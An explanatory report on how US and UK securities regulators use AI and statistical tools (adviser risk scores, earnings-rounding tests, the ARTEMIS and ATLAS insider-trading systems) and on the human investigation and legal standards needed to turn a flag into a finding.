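# AI Tools and Human Judgment in Securities Supervision and Enforcement

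## How securities regulators find and prove violations

Securities regulators are public bodies that police the markets in shares, bonds and investment funds, and the firms that trade, sell and manage them. They include the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also oversees the conduct of banks and insurers. Both use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to decide which firms to inspect and which trades to question, but people still investigate, bring charges and decide cases. How much a tool's output can contribute to a case, and what people have to add to it, depends on how the agencies work.

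Much of that work is examination, a routine inspection in which staff ask a firm for its records and check them against the rules, often without suspecting anything in particular. The SEC examines investment advisers (firms that manage money or give investment advice for a fee), funds, broker-dealers and clearing agencies, among others. It published a new handbook on the process in October 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), a firm generally has two weeks to produce the first documents and can discuss possible problems with examiners at an exit conference. If examiners then send a deficiency letter listing what they think is wrong, the firm typically has 30 days to answer. The letter is not a ruling that the firm broke the law, but examiners can refer serious matters to enforcement staff.

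Market monitoring is the separate job of watching orders and trades for signs of insider dealing or manipulation. In the United States, the exchanges do much of the daily monitoring. According to the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), the guide for the agency's enforcement staff, each stock and options exchange monitors its own market. The exchange can investigate what it finds or refer it to the SEC, and it must refer anything outside its jurisdiction. In enforcement, the third job, staff investigate particular people for particular violations and seek penalties, repayment or bans.

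### Why regulators want tools

The SEC cannot examine everyone it oversees. Its priorities for fiscal 2027 cover more than 34,000 registered firms and entities, according to EconoTimes' *SEC sets examination priorities for more than 34,000 firms* (2026). Scott Bauguess, then an SEC economist, told an Atlanta Fed conference in 2018 that the agency had over 12,000 registered advisers and could examine perhaps 10 percent a year. In fiscal 2023 it examined 2,362 advisers, about 15 percent of the total, according to the trade publication Private Funds CFO. Those figures imply nearly 16,000 registered advisers. The SEC forecast 14 percent for each of the next two years. At that rate, if examiners chose advisers at random, an adviser would wait about seven years between examinations on average.

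Falling staff numbers will make that share harder to raise. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, noted that the SEC's 2026 budget request sought significantly fewer employees in every major division, and that the agency predicted a significant decline in the share of advisers and broker-dealers it would examine. For fiscal 2027, the SEC asked for $468.5 million for examinations, less than in 2026. In Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026), the defence lawyer Jessica Magee noted that the budget is tightening when there are already too many registrants for the available staff. The enforcement division has also lost hundreds of employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. The SEC will therefore examine only a minority of advisers in any given year, and it needs some way to choose them.

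The oldest tools are fixed-rule alerts. A person writes a condition, such as an account buying heavily in the week before a takeover announcement, and the software lists every match. Anyone can see why an alert fired, but a rule catches only what its author thought of. Bauguess described the SEC's early word searches of company filings and discussed the case of AIG, the insurer that credit default swaps nearly destroyed in 2008. Searching filings for that term would not have given early warning about AIG.

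Anomaly detection software finds cases that differ from a normal pattern, using data that doesn't identify which cases are violations. It might compare each fund's returns with those of similar funds and flag the most unusual. It measures only how unusual a case is, and many honest firms are unusual. Anomaly detection is a form of unsupervised learning. Another form, which Bauguess said the SEC applied to filings, groups words that tend to occur together into themes, and a person then has to work out what each theme means.

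In supervised learning, people train a model on past cases whose outcomes they have labelled, such as filings that turned out to be fraudulent and filings that did not. The model then gives each new case a risk score, a number for ranking firms or filings by how likely they are to involve a violation. The labels are the weak point because, as Bauguess put it, a regulator can train only on the fraud it has observed, so a type of fraud that nobody has caught provides no examples.

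Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and can then summarise documents, answer questions about them or draft new ones. Their output can be fluent but false. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools and data to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might search a set of emails, open the relevant ones and write a chronology. The FCA has plans for its own agents.

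### From flag to finding

All of these tools produce flags, which mark a firm, filing, account or trade as unusual or risky. For example, a hedge fund might report a small gain nearly every month and almost never a loss. (Hedge funds whose reported returns looked too good to be true were among the SEC's targets in 2018.) A tool compares the fund with its peers and puts it near the top of a list before anyone has formed a view about it.

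The flag becomes a lead when a person judges it worth investigating, which requires some knowledge of what else could explain it. The fund may own loans that seldom trade, so their recorded value barely changes, or someone may have entered the returns incorrectly. The person also needs to know what triggered the flag. Bauguess said that attorneys and accountants found it extremely difficult to use the output of "black box" models in a meaningful way. The SEC was building displays that highlighted the passages in a filing that led to a risk signal, so that a reader could decide whether to investigate it.

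Investigators who have a lead must still collect evidence, which is material that makes a fact relevant to an alleged violation more or less likely. They therefore need an alleged violation first, for instance that the manager invented the fund's returns. Bank statements, price quotes, emails and testimony can support that allegation or help clear the manager. The reported returns are also evidence of what the fund told its investors, whether or not a tool ranked them.

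A finding is a formal conclusion that a fact or violation has been proved, made by a body with the legal authority to reach it. That body must weigh all the evidence, including the accused's response, against a standard of proof. A tool's flags cannot replace this process, however many it produces. Officials can also express strong disapproval without making a finding. In October 2026, the SEC published a report expressing "serious concerns" about an investor group's role in a contest for board seats but, as Morrison Foerster noted, made no findings of violations.

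### One suspicion inside the SEC

Suppose an SEC analyst finds the smooth returns suspicious. An investor or employee could also have reported the same suspicion through the agency's database of tips, complaints and referrals. Staff assess how reliable each submission seems, how detailed it is, and whether it points to a possible violation.

The first formal step is a "matter under inquiry". Under the SEC's manual, a staff attorney and a supervisor decide whether to propose one, and a more senior official (an Associate Director or the head of a specialist unit) approves it. The threshold is low because the purpose is to gather facts. Staff should generally close the matter within sixty days or convert it into an investigation. Conversion needs approval at the same senior level and a fuller analysis of whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, and whether the likely harm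 justifies the staff time.

Investigators can ask anyone for documents, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. The SEC's commissioners vote on that order. From 2009 the enforcement director could issue it alone, but the Commission took that power back in March 2025, according to McGuireWoods. The order names the staff who may put witnesses under oath and demand records. It does not mean the Commission thinks anyone has broken the law. If a witness ignores a subpoena, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

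In the hedge fund case, staff would probably subpoena the fund's bank and its auditor, then question the manager under oath. The manager can bring a lawyer and can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. By this stage the investigators are testing a specific account of what happened, so whether the assets exist matters much more than the tool's ranking.

If staff conclude that the evidence supports charges, they usually send a Wells notice to warn the recipient that they have made a preliminary decision to recommend an enforcement action. The notice needs approval from an Associate Director or unit chief, and then from the enforcement director's office. In it, staff set out the proposed charges and remedies and invite a reply, typically of up to 40 pages or a video of up to 12 minutes. Staff may skip the notice in an emergency, for example when a warning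 would give someone time to move investors' money.

The SEC rewrote this part of the process in February 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of the manual since 2017. Recipients now get four weeks to reply unless time is short. The usual deadline had been two weeks, though staff often extended it, according to Goodwin (2026). Staff typically grant a request for a meeting, and must now hold it within four weeks of receiving the reply, with an official at Associate Director level or above attending. Previously, the wait for a meeting could last months.

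Access to evidence also changed. This probably matters more than the timetable in a case that began in a database, because it is very hard to rebut an inference from data without seeing the data. Under the revised manual, staff should tell the recipient about important evidence that the recipient may not know of, and make reasonable efforts to open relevant parts of the investigative file. The 2017 manual left such disclosure to staff discretion. The new manual still creates no enforceable rights, and staff decide on access case by case, taking into account whether the recipient cooperated earlier. *Milbank Discusses Revised SEC Enforcement Manual* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes as much continuity as change in the new text and predicts that its effect will depend on how staff apply it.

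Staff then send the commissioners a memo that must objectively address the case's strengths and weaknesses, along with any reply to the Wells notice that staff accepted. The commissioners vote either in a closed meeting or one after another, though a single commissioner can act first in an emergency. The Commission has five seats, but only Paul Atkins and Mark Uyeda, both Republicans, remain since Hester Peirce's resignation took effect on October 2, 2026. A rule that took effect the same day lets one commissioner form a quorum when disqualifications leave nobody else able to act.

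A vote to sue is only an accusation. In March 2026 the SEC permanently dropped a long-running fraud suit against the restaurant company FAT Brands and its executives, citing "the evidence developed in discovery", the stage when each side must hand over documents and testimony. An investigation can also end quietly at any point before a suit. In the letter notifying people that an investigation has ended, the SEC states that the notice does not exonerate them.

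Cases that go ahead end in settlement or in a contested decision. When the adviser Snowden Capital settled in October 2026 over conflicts of interest and misleading contract terms, it agreed to pay about $364,590 "without admitting or denying" the SEC's findings. The Commission has the power to make formal findings, but no judge or jury tested these, so the settled order is not equivalent to a verdict. Since May 2026, when the SEC rescinded a 1972 rule, people who settle may also deny the allegations in public.

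The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (SEC, 2026). Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend someone based on an existing conviction, injunction or similar order, so the hard work of proof had already been done in another proceeding.

### The standard of proof and who applies it

The SEC must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation is more likely than not. The Supreme Court upheld this standard for the agency's in-house proceedings in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Commission had barred Charles Steadman, who ran mutual funds, from the advisory business. Steadman argued that the SEC should have to meet a stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, because the sanctions were severe and proof of intent to defraud often rests on circumstantial evidence and inference. The Court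 disagreed, holding that the statute governing agency hearings sets the ordinary civil standard. The same standard applies when the SEC sues in federal court, and it covers every element of the violation. In most fraud cases, one element is scienter, which means intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though most courts also accept recklessness.

Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Civil and criminal cases often proceed at the same time. In October 2026 the SEC sued two former executives of Linqto, a platform for investing in private companies. Both already faced criminal charges in New York over the same business.

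*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) changed who applies the standard of proof, but not the standard itself. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before one of its own administrative law judges, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC must now take contested cases of that kind to federal court and persuade jurors who may never have read a fund's accounts. It still uses in-house proceedings for settled orders and follow-on bars.

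### The FCA's route

The FCA can impose penalties itself under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Its staff open an investigation by appointing investigators, without a vote like the SEC's on a formal order. The investigators can demand documents and compel people to answer questions. Witnesses generally cannot refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but the law restricts the use of their compelled answers against them, both in criminal trials and when the FCA seeks a penalty for market abuse.

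When a case is contested, the investigators take it to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, which is part of the FCA but separate from the investigating staff. If the committee agrees that there is a case, it issues a warning notice with the proposed penalty and the reasons. This resembles a Wells notice, but the Act requires it and gives the recipient a right to see the material the FCA relied on and any material that might undermine the case. SEC staff have far more discretion at the comparable stage. The recipient can respond in writing and in person, after which the committee either drops the case or issues a decision notice. If the person settles, senior FCA executives make the decision instead of the committee.

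Anyone who disputes a decision notice has 28 days to refer it to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The Tribunal hears the case afresh rather than just reviewing the committee's reasoning. It can consider new evidence, and in a penalty case it decides for itself what action, if any, is appropriate. Its panels usually combine a judge with members who know the financial industry, unlike an American jury. The FCA has to prove its case there on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. It can also prosecute some offences, including insider dealing, in the criminal courts, where it must meet the criminal standard.

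## Risk scores for investment advisers and company financial statements

The SEC has chosen some of its examination targets with a model that scores investment advisers from their regulatory filings. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) described two stages. The first uses anomaly detection to find unusual filings, and the second uses supervised learning on the results of past examinations.

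### How the SEC's adviser model works

The first stage begins with topic modelling. The SEC's technique, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of topics, and every topic as a list of words, each with a probability. The software adjusts the topics and the mixtures until they fit the words in the filings as well as possible. One topic might be dominated by "custodian", "cash" and "statements", and another by "performance", "fee" and "hedge". The software also estimates the proportion of each topic in each filing, perhaps 30 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. An adviser stands out if its proportions are far from those of similar firms.

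What a filing leaves out can matter too. According to Bauguess, SEC economists applied topic modelling to public companies' filings and found that companies that had faced enforcement action over their financial reporting made less use of a topic related to discussing performance, which would fit with playing down bad news.

The first stage also measures tone by counting words that have negative connotations in finance. This requires a specialised word list, because words like "liability" sound negative in ordinary English but are routine in financial accounts.

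In the second stage, staff train a supervised model on these measurements and the outcomes of past examinations. The model identifies which combinations of topics and tone tended to go with serious problems, then scores every adviser, including those that nobody has examined recently. Because its labels come from examinations, the score predicts what examiners are likely to conclude, which isn't quite the same as whether the adviser broke the law.

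Staff use the scores to help set examination priorities. Bauguess said that a heightened risk score often has an innocent explanation, so expert staff evaluate the output critically. He also said that a prediction should never be the sole basis of an enforcement action. At the Atlanta Fed conference in 2018, he added that the SEC checks each year how well its models identified targets and records who changed a model and why, though such controls were not very robust in the first couple of years.

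### What "five times better than random" means

Bauguess reported that in back-tests, which run a model on past data with known outcomes, the algorithms were "five times better than random" at identifying language in advisers' filings that could merit a referral to enforcement. The practical meaning of this ratio depends on the share of all advisers who merit referral.

Suppose 2 percent of advisers merit referral. Examiners who picked 100 advisers at random would expect to find 2 who did. With a model five times better than random selection, they would find 10 for the same amount of work, and the other 90 would be false positives. If there were 1,000 advisers in total, 20 would merit referral, so the model would have missed half of them.

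At a base rate of 0.5 percent, the same model would produce 39 false alarms for every hit, while at 10 percent, half its flags would be correct. The length of the list also matters, because a list of every adviser would be no better than random. Bauguess gave neither the base rate nor the size of the flagged group, so we cannot tell from his claim how many of the SEC's flags were correct. The claim does show that the tool could save examiners a lot of time.

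### Predicting fraud from advisers' disclosures

Academic researchers have published fuller figures for a simpler model. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) used data from 2001 to 2006 from Form ADV, the SEC filing in which registered advisers must disclose information about past violations, conflicts of interest, oversight and other matters. It found that an investor who avoided the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have escaped 29 percent of fraud cases and over 40 percent of the money lost.

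In *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors*, Farizo (2020) extended this work with Dimmock and Gerken. They searched the SEC's published enforcement filings from August 2001 to the end of 2016, reviewed the relevant cases by hand, and found 639 frauds by registered advisers against their clients. They matched each case to the firm's Form ADV answers. The SEC's public files lacked much of this history, so they obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) released the data.

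Each row of their main dataset is one firm in one year. The researchers took the firm's most recent answers from before the year began and used them to predict whether it would commit fraud during the year. Their method, probit regression, gives each answer a weight, adds up the weighted answers, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)$$

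Here each $x$ is an answer on the form, each $b$ is its weight, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Past regulatory violations had a weight of 0.323, and an interest in clients' transactions, such as selling securities to them directly, had a weight of 0.317. For a firm whose other answers imply a 1 percent chance of fraud, a past violation raises the estimate to about 2.2 percent. If the firm also has an interest in clients' transactions, the estimate rises to about 4.5 percent, more than four times the original, though the firm is still very probably honest.

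Paying for client referrals also predicted fraud. Fraud was less common at firms with larger average accounts, perhaps because big clients check more carefully, and at firms whose chief compliance officer had no other job. The researchers did not claim that any of these features caused or prevented fraud, and a firm planning a fraud also chooses how to organise itself.

To measure accuracy, they set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 5 percent of the clean rows. The table shows the results at that threshold for all advisers, for advisers with no past legal or regulatory violations, and for frauds in their first year only. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

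| Test | Fraud rows | Caught | False positives | False positives per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 1,260 | 341 (27.1%) | 6,360 | 19 |
| No past violations | 673 | 89 (13.2%) | 5,101 | 57 |
| New frauds only | 228 | 68 (29.8%) | 6,411 | 94 |

In the first test, about 5 percent of the flagged rows were frauds, compared with 1 percent of all rows. This is another model that did roughly five times better than random selection, but about 19 out of 20 of its flags were wrong.

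Without data on past violations, the model caught only half as large a share of the frauds. A regulator would probably suspect firms with a record anyway, so the 13.2 percent is a better measure of what the model adds. The last row matters most for stopping fraud early. The model produced 94 false positives for each new fraud it caught, although some of those were firms in the middle of an older fraud, which this test did not count as a detection.

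At the same false positive rate, the model caught 61.8 percent of frauds by rogue employees but only 20.5 percent of firm-wide frauds, which senior executives committed or knowingly accepted. Firm-wide frauds made up 83 percent of the cases and cost investors $93.5 million on average, compared with $11.7 million for frauds by rogue employees. Farizo suggests that senior managers can choose policies that make detection less likely, while a rogue employee has to work around existing controls.

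### Why fraud is hard to learn

A regulator can train a model only on the fraud it has observed, so undiscovered frauds in the training data are usually labeled "clean". The model therefore learns to give low scores to firms that resemble those whose fraud went undetected.

Some frauds from 2001 to 2006 came to light only after Dimmock and Gerken had collected their data, so their original study counted those firms as clean. Such delays are normal. The median fraud in the longer study lasted three years. Veros Partners, for example, raised money from clients in 2013 and 2014 for loans to farmers but used it to repay earlier investors, and the SEC did not sue until April 2015. Very few frauds appear in the data for 2014 and 2015, most likely because many had not yet surfaced.

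The model's weights reflect recorded fraud, so a feature can be predictive because it is associated with committing fraud or with getting caught. Past violations may signal a badly run firm, but they may also attract scrutiny, while similar fraud at firms with no record goes unnoticed. Custody of clients' assets makes theft easier, yet firms with custody had slightly less recorded fraud. Stricter audits may have deterred fraud at these firms, or custody may have helped fraudsters hide it.

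The labels also depend on how the regulator selects cases. According to *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2012), earlier studies found that a firm's distance from SEC offices and the career concerns of SEC attorneys influence which cases get attention. A model trained on those cases could rate firms as riskier because they are near an SEC office.

Using the scores to choose which advisers to examine can make all this worse. A hypothetical regulator oversees 1,000 advisers, half of whom pay for client referrals. In each half, 20 advisers (4 percent) are breaking the rules. The regulator's early cases happened to involve advisers who paid for referrals, so its model ranks those advisers first. It can examine 100 advisers a year and takes them all from the top of the list. After five years it has examined every adviser who pays for referrals, caught 20 violators, and examined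 none of the other 500. If it retrains the model and treats unexamined advisers as clean, the model will estimate a violation rate of 4 percent in the first group and zero in the second. The regulator will then spend the next five years examining the same 500 advisers.

The regulator could remove the false zero by leaving unexamined firms out of the training data, but the model would then have no training data on about half the industry. A model trained on examination outcomes, as the SEC's was, is exposed to this gap even if it avoids the false zero.

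### What random examinations add

Suppose the regulator in this example chooses 20 of its 100 annual examinations at random from all 1,000 advisers. About 10 of those 20 will be of firms that don't pay for referrals. Over five years, those 50 examinations should find about two violators, with an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. Two out of 50 is a rough estimate of the true rate, but even one violator would show that the estimate of zero was wrong.

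Random examinations are also the only ones that give a fair estimate of the base rate, because the model does not influence who is in the sample. Staff can look up the scores of any violators they find this way. If most had low scores, the model is missing a kind of misconduct that back-tests on old cases would not reveal.

In this example, the random picks did not reduce the number of advisers found who merit referral, because the score was useless, but they do reduce it when a score works. In the earlier case, 2 percent of all advisers and 10 percent of flagged ones merit referral. A hundred examinations of flagged advisers would find 10 that merit referral, while 80 flagged and 20 random ones would find about 8.4. In two years out of three, the 20 random examinations would find no advisers that merit referral.

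Bauguess said in 2018 that the SEC was trying to add a random component, partly because models trained on old misconduct may miss new kinds, but that it was "extremely difficult" to convince an organisation with limited resources to look for problems at random. That reluctance is understandable, because time spent on a random examination that finds nothing could have gone to a high-scoring firm. But without some random examinations, the agency can't tell whether low-scoring firms are honest or have problems it hasn't looked for.

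### Testing models on company accounts

Models that detect accounting fraud at public companies have the same trouble with labels, and frauds that last several years can also inflate the models' test results. Yang Bao and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to detect accounting fraud at US public companies. Stephen Walker then published a critique of how their test handled frauds that spanned both the training and test years. Bao and colleagues published a reply and a correction.

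Frauds that last several years can make a model look better in testing than it is. Suppose a company overstates its inventory from 2001 to 2004, and researchers train a model on data up to 2002 and test it on 2003. The training data already include this company, labelled as a fraud, and its 2003 accounts look much like its 2002 accounts. The model can therefore flag the company correctly because of that resemblance, which is little evidence that it would detect fraud at a company outside the training data. The test may also rely on information that was not available at the time. If nobody discovered the fraud until 2005, a regulator using the model in 2003 would not have had the fraud label for 2002.

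In the adviser study, Farizo and his colleagues guarded against the first of these problems by dividing the firms at random into ten groups, keeping all of a firm's years together. They fitted the model on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until each group had been the test group. They repeated this 20 times. On average the model caught 27.0 percent of frauds, almost the same as before, so it was not just recognising firms it had already seen.

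Those tests still mixed early and late years. A harder test applied the 2012 article's weights, which were based on data from 2001 to 2006, to later years. The old model caught about 20 percent of frauds from 2007 to 2011, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5 percent of clean firms. After 2011 its results fluctuated because so few cases were known.

Several things could explain the decline. The early years included many cases of mutual fund late trading, where advisers let favoured investors trade after the day's price was set, and the model was very good at predicting those. Firms may also have changed their behaviour because regulation changed after the financial crisis and the SEC made more Form ADV data public. The decline could also have been chance. The 20 percent figure is probably a better guide than the 27 percent for a regulator deciding how much to rely on such a model next year.

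### The missing fours

Some tools look for a single telltale pattern instead of weighing dozens of variables. One of the best known involves earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Companies report EPS to the nearest cent. *Don't Fear the Four* (Zicklin School of Business, 2023) explains that fractions of half a cent or more round up and smaller ones round down, so a company that earned 13.4 cents a share reports 13 cents, and one that earned 13.5 reports 14. For a company with 100 million shares, a tenth of a cent per share is only $100,000 of profit, so a small accounting change can raise reported EPS by a full cent.

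If nobody paid attention to rounding, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place of earnings per share about 10 percent of the time. Nadya Malenko and Joseph Grundfest calculated unrounded earnings per share from company filings and found too few fours in that place, a pattern they called "quadrophobia". Their early analysis covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings* reports that in a later sample of more than 15,000 companies, four appeared 8.7 percent of the time.

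In *Quadrophobia*, Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) turned each company's history of missing fours into a measure of aggressive reporting, which predicted later restatements, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder class actions. The shortage of fours was more pronounced when rounding up let a company meet analysts' forecasts, when executives' pay depended more closely on the share price, and when a company expected to breach the terms of its debt. Chance would not produce those connections, so at least some managers must be nudging the figures.

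Detecting this pattern in one company is much harder than detecting it across thousands. A shortfall from 10 percent to 8.7 percent means that 13 fours are missing from every 1,000 figures, but the digits don't show which of the other figures used to be fours. Five years of quarterly reports give only 20 digits per company. If each digit is equally likely and independent of the others, about 12 percent of companies that never nudge their figures would still report no fours in that time.

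A manager who does nudge the figures upward may be acting legally, because accounting requires many estimates and the rules may allow a slightly more favourable one. An early version of *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest, 2009) acknowledged that the pattern could result from proper accounting, but noted that it was still associated with a tendency towards other problems. The pattern is therefore a reasonable basis for asking a company questions.

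In June 2018, BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018) reported that SEC enforcement officials had sent queries to at least 10 companies about accounting adjustments that could have raised their reported EPS, and linked the inquiry to the research on missing fours. In September 2020, the SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, against the carpet maker Interface and the bank holding company Fulton Financial. The announcement said the initiative used "risk-based data analytics" to uncover violations, but did not mention missing fours or explain what had led the SEC to these two companies.

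### What investigators found at Interface

The order in the first case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), compares, entry by entry, what the company recorded in five consecutive quarters in 2015 and 2016 with what its own forecasts and contracts required. The order hardly depends on statistics.

The clearest example is the third quarter of 2015. Analysts expected earnings of 31 cents a share, and the first draft of Interface's internal accounts was 2 cents short. The company's controller told staff to book adjustments to achieve "a pick up of about 740k". Later that day, he and his staff cut the recorded expense for a stock grant by $628,000. By its own best estimates, the company also needed to set aside about $1.67 million more for management bonuses, but the controller had staff add only $100,000.

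Updated accounts were still just short of the target. The controller and the chief financial officer then had staff reverse the entire $225,000 Interface had set aside for a consultant's annual bonus, even though the company still owed the money. That added two-tenths of a cent to EPS, just enough to round up to 31 cents. The research on missing fours predicts this behaviour, but rounding was only a small part of the problem. The SEC found that Interface had overstated its pre-tax income for the quarter by 12 percent and should have missed the forecast by 4 cents.

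To show that these entries were wrong, investigators needed the bonus formula to work out the correct amounts. Managers received 100 percent of their potential bonus if the company met its targets and up to 150 percent if it exceeded them. In the second quarter of 2015, Interface's forecasts implied the maximum payout, but its accounts provided for well under 100 percent. Investigators also had written instructions from the controller, including one explaining that cutting the bonus provision would limit the effect of an unexpected $725,000 death benefit to about "a 250k hit". The death benefit did not change how much the company would owe in bonuses.

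The documents themselves needed checking, because Interface employees gave the SEC records that falsely suggested certain entries had been properly supported at the time. One employee certified documents as original business records although they had been modified after the investigation began. Interface promptly told the SEC when it learned of this, and carried out an internal review.

Interface agreed to pay $5 million, the chief financial officer $70,000 and the controller $45,000, all without admitting or denying the findings. The antifraud provisions that the SEC applied to the company and the controller require only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that either intended to deceive, although it had the emails.

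### What investigators found at Fulton

Fulton's case began with the mortgage servicing rights it owned, which are rights to collect fees for handling borrowers' payments. When the rights lost value in 2016, Fulton recorded a $3 million allowance, which reduced its profits. Accounting rules required Fulton to reverse the allowance if the value recovered, and the reversal would increase its profits. Fulton told investors that an outside expert valued the rights each quarter and that management only checked whether the expert's inputs were reasonable.

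According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020), by the end of 2016 Fulton had already reversed $1.7 million of the allowance, using a November valuation, and its EPS was in line with analysts' expectations. The expert's December report then gave a higher value, which justified reversing the remaining $1.3 million too. A Fulton manager asked whether there was any chance to revisit the assumptions "to lower the value". The expert replied that "giving you a lower value is not a problem" and sent a new report within a couple of hours. Fulton told neither its external auditor nor its board's audit committee about the original report or the exchange.

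In the next quarter, Fulton was comfortably beating forecasts and again kept the $1.3 million allowance. Its audit committee heard that the expert's report had come too late to use. But the report had arrived on the second day of the closing process, and Fulton had made entries later than that in other quarters. An employee who asked why the allowance was still there was told that it largely offset an unrelated adjustment. Investigators could compare the two explanations with each other and with the company's written policy, which neither matched.

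Fulton finally reversed the allowance in mid-2017, which raised EPS by a cent in a quarter when the company would otherwise have missed the forecast. By the SEC's figures, the original $3 million was worth a little over a cent a share, so $1.3 million was worth about half a cent, and rounding presumably accounts for the rest of the increase.

Fulton paid $1.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings, over violations of reporting, record-keeping and internal control rules. Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020) notes that the SEC did not find fraud. A test for suspicious rounding up might have picked out the quarter in which Fulton gained its extra cent. It would not have picked out the two earlier quarters, when the company held its earnings down and where investigators found the second valuation report and the emails behind it.

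## Detecting suspicious trading

Regulators also search trading records, mainly for insider trading. In US law this broadly means buying or selling a security based on important non-public information, in breach of a duty of confidence. The records show which account traded what and when, but not what the trader knew, so analysts look for trades that would make more sense if the trader had known the news in advance.

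### Starting from the security or from the trader

The traditional search starts with a security. Suppose a company announces a takeover and its share price jumps 30 percent, but trading had already picked up the week before. The regulator lists everyone who bought that week and compares the list with the people who knew about the deal, such as executives, bankers and lawyers. This works well if a purchase was large or the buyer has an obvious connection to the company. But someone who spent $2,000 through a friend's account would be hard to spot among thousands of buyers.

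The other search starts with traders and looks for those who have repeatedly bought just before good news or sold just before bad news. A purchase too small to notice by itself can matter if the same account also bought before six other takeovers. The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center, part of the enforcement division's Market Abuse Unit, can search several years of data and billions of orders for such patterns, according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin.

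For this kind of search, analysts need a list of announcements that moved prices, with the time each piece of news became public. The time matters because newspapers often report a deal before the companies announce it, and someone who bought after reading the report may have had no inside information. Software then matches each account's trades to the list and counts how many came shortly before the news and in the profitable direction.

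Say an account bought shares in 40 companies over two years, and nine of those purchases came within ten days before good news. If 4 percent of ordinary purchases are that well timed, we would expect 1.6. For $n$ independent purchases, each with probability $p$ of being well timed, the probability of at least $k$ well-timed ones is:

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Here that comes to about 1 in 43,000. A figure that low is a good reason to look at the account, although a market with millions of accounts will produce some records like this by chance.

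The 4 percent could also be the wrong comparison. Some investors specialise in companies that look like takeover targets, and perhaps 15 percent of their purchases would come just before good news anyway. At that rate, we would expect six such purchases out of 40, and there would be nine or more about 14 percent of the time. Analysts therefore need to know how each trader usually behaves to judge whether a record is unusual for that trader.

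The size and type of a trade matter too. Someone who normally puts $3,000 into large companies looks suspicious if they spend $20,000 on options in a small one two days before a takeover. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. If that price is above the current share price, the option is "out of the money". It is cheap and often expires worthless, but its value can multiply if a takeover pushes the share price up. Such options therefore appeal both to people who know a deal is coming and to people who like to gamble.

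The last step is to link accounts. If two accounts were used to buy shares in the same five obscure companies within days of each other, they may have the same owner, or their owners may have the same source or read the same newsletter. A shared phone number, address or employer can help explain the similar trades, and can connect accounts that don't stand out individually. Analysts have to be careful, because if they pick out the most successful accounts and then look for any connection between the owners, they will often find one. Many people who work in finance went to the same few universities or have worked for the same few banks.

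### ARTEMIS and ATLAS

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes two SEC tools for detecting insider trading. ARTEMIS (the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System) looks for people who trade on inside information repeatedly. ATLAS (the Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System) looks for people doing it for the first time, who are harder to find because they have no earlier suspicious trades.

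ARTEMIS combines the two kinds of search, and people make several of the decisions. It begins with important events that companies announce on Form 8-K between their regular reports, such as the dismissal of a chief executive or a court judgment. The SEC's software classifies these forms by the words they contain, ignoring word order, and a supervised model then picks out events and market changes that may deserve investigation.

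An examiner reviews the results. If the examiner suspects insider trading in a stock, staff send the relevant brokers a "bluesheet" request for a full record of trading in that stock or its options over a period the staff choose. These requests create work for brokers, so staff are supposed to have a firm basis for making them. ARTEMIS then uses anomaly detection to compare each trader's behaviour with the trader's own history and with the behaviour of everyone else in the SEC's database of past bluesheets. In 2020 the SEC's trading database held more than six billion records.

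The SEC chose anomaly detection because good labels are hard to get, as they are for fraud. The main weakness of ARTEMIS is probably its database. As Engstrom and colleagues pointed out, the database contains only trading that staff already had a reason to request, so ARTEMIS compares suspicious traders with other people who traded around suspicious events. The database may also leave out a trader's failures. The investor who bought shares in 40 companies might appear in the bluesheets only for the nine purchases that came before major news, because staff had no reason to request data on the other 31. The investor would then look much more suspicious than the full record would suggest.

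ATLAS also uses bluesheet data, but it does not need confirmed cases. Staff define about half a dozen measurements of a trade, each with an intuitive explanation, then divide traders into those who lost money and those who made money. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the typical measurements of the traders who lost money. ATLAS applies that boundary to those who made money and treats any who fall outside it as suspicious.

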